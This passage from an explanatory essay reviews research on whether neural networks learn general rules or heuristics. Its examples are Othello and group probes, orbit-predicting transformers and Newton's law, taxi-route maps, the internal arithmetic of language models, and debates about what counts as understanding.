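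Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal activity, using a linear map to match one model's activity to another's. On random games, the matched activity had a cosine similarity of 74 to 93 percent, where 100 percent means identical directions. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and 27 to 38 percent of their predicted moves were illegal, so they hadn't reliably learned the rules. Models that had all learned similar heuristics would also have similar internal activity, and the study didn't examine how the models compute their moves.

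The kind of games a network is trained on matters as well as the number. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games treated a board the same way regardless of the opening that led to it.

### When a probe finds nothing

*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) applied similar tests to groups. A group is a set with an operation that obeys a few laws. One example is the whole numbers from 0 to 99 with addition modulo 100. Every group has an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. In this example, it is 0. Many groups contain smaller groups, called subgroups. The even numbers form one here, since the sum of two even numbers modulo 100 is always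 even.

The researchers trained small networks to carry out the operation without giving them any information about subgroups. Linear probes could often detect whether both inputs belonged to a particular subgroup, and did so more accurately than for a random set of the same size. The random set is the right control because a probe might identify any set of inputs by memorising its members. The results varied a lot between training runs. For rearrangements of five objects, the probes failed on transformers that learned the task within 20 to 50 passes through the data but succeeded on those that took more than 100.

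None of the tests showed that the networks had learned the special role of the identity element. At every stage of training, networks were about as accurate on problems involving the identity as on the others. When the researchers left some elements out of the training data entirely, no network could reliably combine them with the identity, although the answer is the element itself. Kvinge and colleagues can't tell whether the networks never learned the identity's role or the tests missed it. The same doubt applied to the linear probes for black and white discs until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels.

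There are two reasons to give this failure little weight. First, the networks receive each element as an arbitrary symbol, so if an element never appears as an input, nothing in training connects its input symbol with its output symbol. A network would then get the answer wrong even if it had learned that the identity changes nothing. Second, the rule for modular addition doesn't require treating 0 specially. In the clock algorithm, adding 0 is a turn of 0 degrees and takes the same steps as adding any other number.

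## Accurate prediction without the law: planetary orbits and street maps

In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun. If the sun and planet have masses m₁ and m₂ and are a distance r apart, the strength of this force is

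F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Either description is enough to predict the orbit of a single planet, but Newton's law also covers tides, falling objects and spacecraft. A network could therefore predict orbits almost perfectly without computing a force.

### One network, five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and left out the planets' pull on one another. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

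On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth that of a program that repeats the last known position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a new task, to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces and scaled them so that the largest force on each orbit was 1. This scaling removes the masses, so the network only had to learn that the force points towards the sun and falls with the square of the distance, but its predictions were poor.

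In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits data, to find the law of gravity implied by its predictions. Five random samples of systems gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't contain the distance, r.

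For comparison, the researchers built a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the force only by looking up the two most similar states in its training data, yet the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The force was easy to predict with the right quantities as input.

The comparison model had an advantage, because almost nothing about a planet's mass can be inferred from its orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be inferred from the bodies' movements. That network's formula, m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

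The network may not have applied five definite laws, even though the search found five formulas. If the network's predictions were bad enough, the search would have fitted their errors, which differ from sample to sample. Either way, the evidence that the network hadn't learned Newton's law is strong.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes used on Othello-GPT, it doesn't read a network's internal activity. It examines what the network learns from a small amount of new data. For Othello, it has five steps:

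1. Collect many lists of opening moves, including different lists that lead to the same board.
2. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all lists leading to it have the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other lists.
5. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of lists.

Because the labels are random, no prediction for a new board is right or wrong. What matters is whether the network treats the board as the thing that determines the label. Let φ(x) be the board that the list x leads to, and m(x) the prediction after fine-tuning. The two measures are

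same state, same prediction = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

different state, different prediction = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always outputs 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

They also applied the test to a walker who moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The table compares networks that had learned to predict the next move with networks that started the test untrained:

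| Network | Walker: same state | Walker: different state | Othello: same state | Othello: different state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained networks almost always predicted legal moves, but their scores on the probe were far from perfect. For the walker, the scores fell as the line grew from two positions to five. In Othello, learning to predict moves left the transformer's first score unchanged and lowered its second.

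The trained networks tended to treat different boards as the same when they had the same legal moves. For pairs of different boards, the transformer's second score was 0.46 if the legal moves were the same and 0.63 if they weren't. Training on the next move favours this, because confusing two such boards causes no immediate error.

These results are compatible with the finding that Othello-GPT represents the board, because fine-tuning can use anything in the network's activity, including the order of the moves as well as the board. The second measure is also very strict. A learner that gives similar boards similar labels does badly on it, even though that is sensible in most real tasks. Learning to predict moves had clearly taught the network something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues tested the transformers on which colour had more discs, the one trained on moves was right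 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent.

For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. This agrees with the force test, but neither test explains why a network that predicts positions so well fails.

### Seven thousand unrelated coordinates

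Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found one reason in how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 intervals. Each interval was a separate token, with nothing to indicate which intervals were neighbours.

Applying Newton's law requires the planet's distance from the sun. With the sun at the origin and the planet at (x, y), this distance is a hypotenuse, √(x² + y²), which a network can't compute without the lengths of the legs.

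Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read the coordinates from the trained network's embeddings. The R² was about 0.86, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. In the recovered coordinates, the points of a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. The network might have stored a better map in a form that linear probes can't read, since its accurate predictions suggest it had some precise way to handle positions.

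In smaller experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of intervals V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 intervals, adding data helped less and less.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, but got worse results. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, until the predicted orbit sent the planet into the sun or off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, the network that used numbers predicted orbits better than the one that used tokens, whatever the amount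 of training data.

### Two positions or a hundred

Even this network didn't represent the force precisely. It could use up to 100 past positions, and probes showed that it had learned to represent the ellipse, including the lengths of its two axes and the direction in which it points. Liu and colleagues then trained networks that could see only the last two positions:

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
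|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At lengths in between, the networks shifted steadily from one description to the other.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. If a is the acceleration due to the sun's pull and Δt the time between positions, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

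Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Without the sun's pull, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves this point 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals.

The other network's R² of 0.9 doesn't mean it had learned most of Newton's law. Every sun in these data has the same mass, so the planet's position alone determines the acceleration. A probe can therefore estimate the force to some extent from any network that tracks the position.

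The equal masses also limit how far the remedy would carry over to Vafa and colleagues' original experiment, where the suns' masses differed by up to a factor of ten. A network can't infer a sun's mass from two positions. It would need at least a third to determine how strongly the path bends.

### The ellipse makes better forecasts

The networks that saw more past positions, and so represented the ellipse, made better long forecasts than those that represented the force. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse networks' greater robustness to noise. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred points averages out the errors in those points, whereas the force-based method has to estimate the planet's velocity from only two points.

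The effect can be large even if the force is exactly right. Suppose the latest position of the planet in the example is 0.001 too far along the orbit. The planet then seems to be moving 0.005 too fast, and at that speed it would follow a larger orbit that takes 1.5 percent longer. After one orbit, the forecast is off by about 0.09, or 90 times the original error.

This is a problem for the first of the three claims in the Pythagoras argument, that a model with the rule predicts better, although the two kinds of network didn't have the same information. An astronomer who knows Newton's law and has all hundred positions can find the orbit that best fits them, which should work at least as well as fitting an ellipse. The force-based network predicted less accurately because it received only two positions, a limit Liu and colleagues had to impose to make it learn the force.

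The ellipse and Kepler's law for a planet's speed along it are exact for every planet in these data, so together they are a rule for this domain, rather than a shortcut like multiplying the longer leg by 1.25. Newton's law is deeper because it also holds outside the domain, but training didn't reward a network for learning a rule that does. The Pythagoras argument gives a reason to expect a network to learn some rule that fits its data, but no reason to expect the most general one.

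### New motions and new questions

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares Newton's force with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If both have strength 1 at a distance of 1, a planet moving at speed 1 follows the same circle under either force. A recording of that orbit, however long or precise, therefore can't be used to determine which force is acting.

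A different experiment, in which the object starts at rest at a distance of 2, can distinguish the two forces. Its initial acceleration is 1/4 under Newton's force and 2 under the spring-like one, and after 0.4 time units the predicted distances differ by 0.138. With a typical measurement error of 0.1, a single reading would be closer to the wrong prediction about a quarter of the time, but the average of 16 readings would be closer to it only about 0.3 percent of the time. Elongated orbits would also distinguish the forces, because a spring-like force puts the sun at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus.

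Newton's law should similarly predict motion better than an ellipse does when the path is no longer elliptical, for example when two heavy planets pull on each other or a spacecraft fires its engine. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to predict unfamiliar motion and a curve-fitting model to fail, but they describe this as speculation and didn't test it.

The deeper law should also help with new questions about familiar orbits, such as how strong the force is at a given point. Vafa and colleagues tested their own network on this kind of question, and it failed. Liu and colleagues showed with probes that their two-position network represents the force, but this doesn't show that the network would learn new tasks faster.

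Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 intervals but gave each planet's position relative to its star, and trained the network to predict how its own internal activity changes as the planet moves. After seeing 25 forces per orbit, it predicted the direction of the force with an average cosine of 0.54, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary network. A perfect prediction would score 1, and 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees between the predicted and true directions. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores were 0.41 and 0.27, although the direction of the force doesn't depend on the mass. The improvement over the ordinary network is modest and comes from a single training run.

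Christou and colleagues also trained a network to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its average squared error in forecasting positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14, and it beat the ordinary network in all five pairs of runs. But it beat a network trained on a varying quantity in only three of five, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training signal and not from the physical law.

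Language models can draw on what they have read about physics. Vafa and colleagues gave three advanced models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions along an orbit and 10 of 450 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. The models' estimates of the other 440 were mostly poor. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) lets a model run experiments in simulated worlds with altered laws. In one world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly found that gravity weakened in proportion to 1/r, but it missed a constant northward push. As with the circular orbit, a law can explain much of what happens and still leave out part of the physics.

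### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In 2024, a year before the orbit study, an overlapping group found a similar gap between prediction and understanding in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*). Each route lists a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-east. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections between them.

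The true world here is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and moves from each state to exactly one next state for a given input. A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and each input is a direction that moves the taxi to a new intersection.

Nearly all the turns the transformers predicted were legal, but a simple game shows why this is weak evidence that they learned the street map. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of game states.

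Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is possible after one is possible after the other. Their compression score measures how well a network respects this. They also forced the taxi to take random detours and checked whether it still reached its destination by legal turns:

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
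|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |
| (True map) | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips, but it failed on almost a third of trips when detours were forced at one turn in a hundred.

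The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the network trained on random routes produced. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map looked much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent and that its errors weren't just occasional mistakes.

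### Lost on a correct map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random routes and came to the opposite conclusion. From that activity, they could identify 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy, and they could usually tell which intersection a given turn leads to.

Interventions showed that the network uses this information. When the researchers changed the network's internal representation of its position to an intersection next to the destination, its next turn was right for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases. The turn was right for that position in none of the cases without the change, and in 8 percent when they inserted random intersections instead.

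The network's errors came mainly from losing track of where it was. It represents thousands of intersections in a fairly small space, so the representations overlap. When a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, which is rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the network can confuse it with another. It then picks a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. Random errors don't follow this pattern closely, which may explain why they produced a better map in the 2024 study.

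The taxi network represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, so many of these mix-ups do no harm. Vafa and colleagues had treated this kind of grouping in Othello as a sign that the networks weren't using the board, but in the taxi network it exists alongside an accurate map.

Beckmann and colleagues also strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. So losing track of the position explains a large part of the illegal turns, but it probably doesn't fully explain the compression score.

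Their defence doesn't cover the networks trained on shortest routes, for which only 13 to 17 percent of intersections passed the same test. The network trained on 31 million varied shortest routes did hardly better than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. The amount of data may still have played a part, since the network trained on random routes had 91 million. Shortest routes also never include a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so predicting them requires little knowledge of the streets that good routes avoid.

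Some of the remaining weakness of the network trained on random routes came from stopping training too early. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance was still improving after one pass through the random routes, so they trained for six passes. An ordinary transformer then had a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85 percent of routes with frequent detours. When they also trained it to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next turn, these rose to 0.71 and 95 percent. The added objective rewards a network for keeping all the information it needs in one compact state, which predicting the next turn alone doesn't require.

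## What the toy results say about large language models

Arithmetic is one of the few subjects on which researchers can compare the computation inside a language model with the computation inside a toy network, because language models learn it from text and its rules are known.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters answer problems such as 226 − 68. To find the parts that mattered, they replaced pieces of a model's internal activity with activity from a different problem and checked how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers for any one operation.

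Most of these neurons follow simple patterns. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. No single neuron identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but their small contributions add up. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", the same term researchers used for Othello-GPT.

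They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent, and fell less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. But on the problems it got wrong, these neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

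In modular addition, a rule replaces a memorised table late in training. Nikankin and colleagues saw no such switch in Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from different stages of training. Its arithmetic heuristics built up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000. But the model was already good at arithmetic in the first snapshot they examined, so they could have missed an earlier switch.

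The models' design may also have favoured heuristics. Llama 3 represents any whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the schoolbook method uses. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied nearly the same models and concluded that these models do use an algorithm. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent.

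They found that the models represent a number n by its size and by its position on four circles. A circle with period T returns to its starting point after T steps. The nine quantities are

n, and cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle forms a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. To add two numbers, the models combine the numbers' helices into the helix of the sum, much as the small networks do with the clock algorithm.

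For the sum 36 + 59, each step on the circle with period 10 is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, shared by all numbers that end in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 342°, the position of both 95 and 195. The size component can distinguish these two.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with one number changed, then inserted activity for the original number. Inserting the model's actual activity raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting activity calculated from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, so the helix's nine quantities contain most of the information the model needs for addition. The helix captured less for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

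The researchers couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They also found that the helix of the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. They say the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even sums could be reading the circle with period 2, and one that responds to a range of sums could be reading the size. *ADAG* (2026), which describes an automatic method for grouping a model's components, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For 18 + 24, one group of components favours sums near 42, but it is active for sums near both 40 and 140. A circle with period 100 would produce this pattern, which would be strange for a stored range of numbers.

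The clock algorithm applies one formula to every pair of numbers, whereas some heuristic neurons in Llama 3 stay inactive on problems that fit their pattern. The evidence suggests that these models have parts of a general method, with gaps.

### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit exactly. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of components in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including a single neuron that tracks the last digit.

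This method combines an estimate with an exact calculation, but its answers are always exact if the estimate is always close enough. It would then count as a rule, even though it isn't the one children learn. So finding an approximate component inside a network doesn't show that the whole network only approximates.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence about the method. Anthropic's tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

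### Removing weights that few texts use

If language models looked up sums in memory, removing memorised material should damage their arithmetic. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried removing such material from OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training text is public.

Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. Averaged over a large sample of text, curvature is high in directions that many texts depend on and close to zero in directions that matter for only a few. The researchers removed the directions with the lowest average curvature from three of the model's layers. The share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could recite word for word fell from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent.

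The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and worked out all three numbers correctly, but then gave their sum as 220 instead of 260.

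Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised arithmetic problems or whether precise calculation needs directions that little else uses. The second explanation could apply even if the model had learned a perfect rule for addition, because most text contains no sums. Their results on facts also suggest the second explanation. A model has to memorise every fact, but after the edit its accuracy changed little on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, and fell by 78 percent on the chief executives of companies. The method seems to separate weights the model uses for many texts from weights it uses for few, which isn't the same as separating rules from stored answers.

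### Learning the highest digit first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer with about 10 million parameters learns arithmetic during training. They trained it on sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, with a separate token for each digit. Children start with the units because they need the carry from each column to add the next. The network learned the thousands digit first and the units last, even when the researchers reversed the answers so that it had to write the units first. Reversing the answers also made learning slower.

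The highest digit is the easiest to predict from a correlation. If one of the four numbers has a large hundreds digit, the thousands digit of the sum is likely to be larger, so the network can improve its predictions by using each number separately. This doesn't work for the units digit. Even if three of the four final digits are known, the sum is equally likely to end in any of the ten digits, so a guess is no better than chance, as with parity when one input is missing.

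Information about carries makes the lower digits easier to learn. For example, if the units column carries nothing, its total is at most 9, so if one of the numbers being added ends in 7, the sum must end in 7, 8 or 9. To test whether the network depends on such information, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random digit. The network then failed to learn most of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

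Networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters learned the digits in the same order, and so did Pythia-1B, a language model that had already been trained on ordinary text. Training on written steps changed the order but didn't produce the order taught in schools.

The order of learning doesn't determine the final method, because a network could learn the parts in an unusual order and still combine them correctly. But Zhao and colleagues found that the parts can interfere with one another. They trained a network to sort lists of four numbers, and it sometimes made a new number from parts of two numbers in the list. This happened in 6.63 percent of tests with pairs such as 6589 and 6682, where the hundreds digits and the units digits give opposite orders, and in 3.61 percent of tests where they give the same order.

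They looked for similar errors in ten open-source language models by lengthening each of 50 word problems with up to six extra clauses, which gave the models more numbers to add. Accuracy fell in all ten, and a common mistake was to leave out or repeat a number. These mistakes resemble the sorting errors but may have a simpler cause. A model that adds correctly but overlooks 2 percent of the numbers would correctly answer 94 percent of sums with three numbers and only 83 percent of sums with nine.

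### Old benchmarks and new proofs

The word problems came from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school math problems. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues used it to create GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers. Models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark. Many people took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

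Those scores on grade-school problems describe models that are now two years old. By late 2026, newer models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so the old scores can't establish what these models are unable to do. In 2025, György and colleagues doubted that the improvements in the newer models of that time were fundamental, because researchers kept finding new failures of the same kind.

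The models' proofs were new, so the models can't have retrieved them from their training data, and retrieving stored answers can't be all that language models do. But the proofs don't show which internal computation produced them. A model could find a proof by applying general rules, or by trying many combinations of familiar steps and discarding those that fail.

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a general argument for such combinations in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assume that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or doing a simple sum. Under this assumption, they show that as a model's loss falls, it becomes competent at larger combinations of skills. There are far too many combinations for all of them to occur in training, since even 1,000 skills form about eight trillion sets of five.

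The argument explains how a model can handle combinations of skills it has never encountered, but it takes each skill as given. The mathematics would be the same whether the model adds by following a rule or by using a bag of heuristics.

### The dispute over synthetic word problems

Researchers disagree about how much a toy task can reveal about language models. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues for using them. Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what text most large models were trained on, so a correct answer to a GSM8K problem could come from skill or from having seen almost the same problem. To rule out the second, researchers have to train a model from scratch on data they fully control.

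A program generates word problems about invented quantities. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. That sum is 7, because all arithmetic is done modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. Other quantities depend on these, and the final question asks for one of them.

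A network similar to GPT-2 solved 99 percent of new problems from the same source. It could also solve problems with 20 to 23 operations after training on problems with at most 15. Even ignoring differences in wording, numbers and order, problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion different solution structures, far too many for a network with about 100 million parameters to store. The network almost always left out unnecessary calculations. To do this, it had to identify which quantities were needed before it wrote the first step, and probes could read this information from its internal activity.

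In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), a review of an earlier version, the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects most of the paper's conclusions. He objects that the problems are nonsense, use only a handful of sentence patterns, and require none of the common sense that real word problems do. For example, because the arithmetic is modulo 23, seven children who each have 20 cookies have two cookies altogether. He adds that a transformer trained only on such sentences isn't a language model. He also discounts the billions of solution structures, since they amount to only four or five choices per operation.

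Davis accepts that the network learned to avoid unnecessary calculations, and finds this interesting. He also anticipates the reply that the problems are meant to be artificial. If so, he asks, why not use plain equations and stop claiming to study word problems?

Davis's criticism is strong on language and common sense, which the experiment removed on purpose, but weaker on memorisation. Uniform sentences make a problem easier to read, but they don't help a small network store billions of solutions. Davis also dismisses the success on longer problems because they are of the same kind as the training problems, but a network that had learned only shortcuts would often fail on them, as transformers have on many other toy tasks.

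Ye and colleagues also found that the network had worked out dependencies between quantities that its solutions never used, and they suggested that it had learned more than its training required. Davis replies that these dependencies were probably useful for predicting the next token, which is what the network was trained to do. This is plausible if training included the problem text. No quantity in these problems can depend on itself, even indirectly, so the dependencies already stated rule out some possible next sentences.

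Ye and colleagues avoid claiming that their findings apply directly to models such as GPT-4. Researchers can check case by case whether a toy result carries over, and in arithmetic the outcome was mixed. Small networks trained on modular addition led researchers to look for circles in language models, and the researchers found them. But the circles have periods that suit decimal numbers, which nobody would have predicted from a network trained modulo 113.

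*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference. When asked questions such as which month is six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 in ordinary decimal arithmetic, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for other cyclic concepts. Because the model represents the months in a circle, the toy results suggest that it would instead add modulo 12 by turning that circle.

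A toy network learns only one task, but a language model can reuse one method of addition across many tasks instead of learning a separate method for each. The result supports the idea that training on varied text favours general procedures. It also shows how interpretation can go wrong, because a researcher who had found only the circle of months would probably have inferred the wrong computation.

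### What people mean by "understanding"

Two people could agree that Llama 3.1 8B gets 98 percent of two-digit sums right, represents numbers on circles, and has neurons that sometimes fail to respond when they should, and still disagree about whether it understands addition. In that case they would disagree only about what "understands" means.

Freeborn argues that in much of the debate, opponents talk past each other because they have no shared definition of understanding. He thinks that understanding comes in degrees, and that neural networks often have a real but "fractured" understanding, made up of many pieces that are each reliable in a limited area instead of a few general principles. He separates the question of whether language models understand language from the question of whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

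*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding into three levels according to what a model represents. The first, conceptual understanding, means connecting different descriptions of the same thing, as when one internal feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The second is keeping track of facts about the world, and the highest is having a compact procedure that connects many facts. The Pythagoras argument is about this highest level. A model can reach it for one task and rely on heuristics for another, so the question of whether language models in general understand has no single answer.

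But the dispute isn't entirely verbal, because people have to decide when to trust a model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who receives an unusual diagnosis from a model. She can't tell from a good benchmark score whether the model is right about this patient. She needs to know whether its answer depends on the causes of the disease or on superficial cues, and she needs that distinction even if she avoids the word "understanding".

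Queloz and Beckmann argue that it is unsafe to assume a language model can use a method it can explain, as we usually assume of people, because many mechanisms of different quality contribute to each of the model's answers. Claude's explanation of carrying the 1 is an example. They propose asking instead whether a model contains a sound mechanism, whether it uses that mechanism on the right problems, and whether the mechanism controls the output. Researchers can investigate all three questions with interventions. A model could contain a sound mechanism and still give a wrong answer because other mechanisms outweighed it.

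György and colleagues set a much stricter standard, which they call exact learning. Ordinary training aims for a low average loss over inputs x from some source, while exact learning aims for a low loss on the worst possible input:

ordinary learning: minimise the average of loss(x)

exact learning: minimise the maximum of loss(x)

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, Llama 3.1 8B has an average loss of 0.02 on two-digit sums. Its maximum loss is 1, the same as for a model that is always wrong. György and colleagues argue that general intelligence requires meeting the stricter standard, maximum loss, because one false step can ruin a deduction and because the developers of a general-purpose system can't know in advance which problems it will face.

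This is the right standard for deciding whether a network has learned a rule in the sense used for triangles. It is less convincing as a requirement for intelligence, since people who know how to add also make mistakes. People check their work or use a calculator, and a language model can write a short program and run it. The addition is then exact even if the network's own arithmetic isn't, but running a program doesn't guarantee that the network has chosen the right calculation or entered the right numbers.
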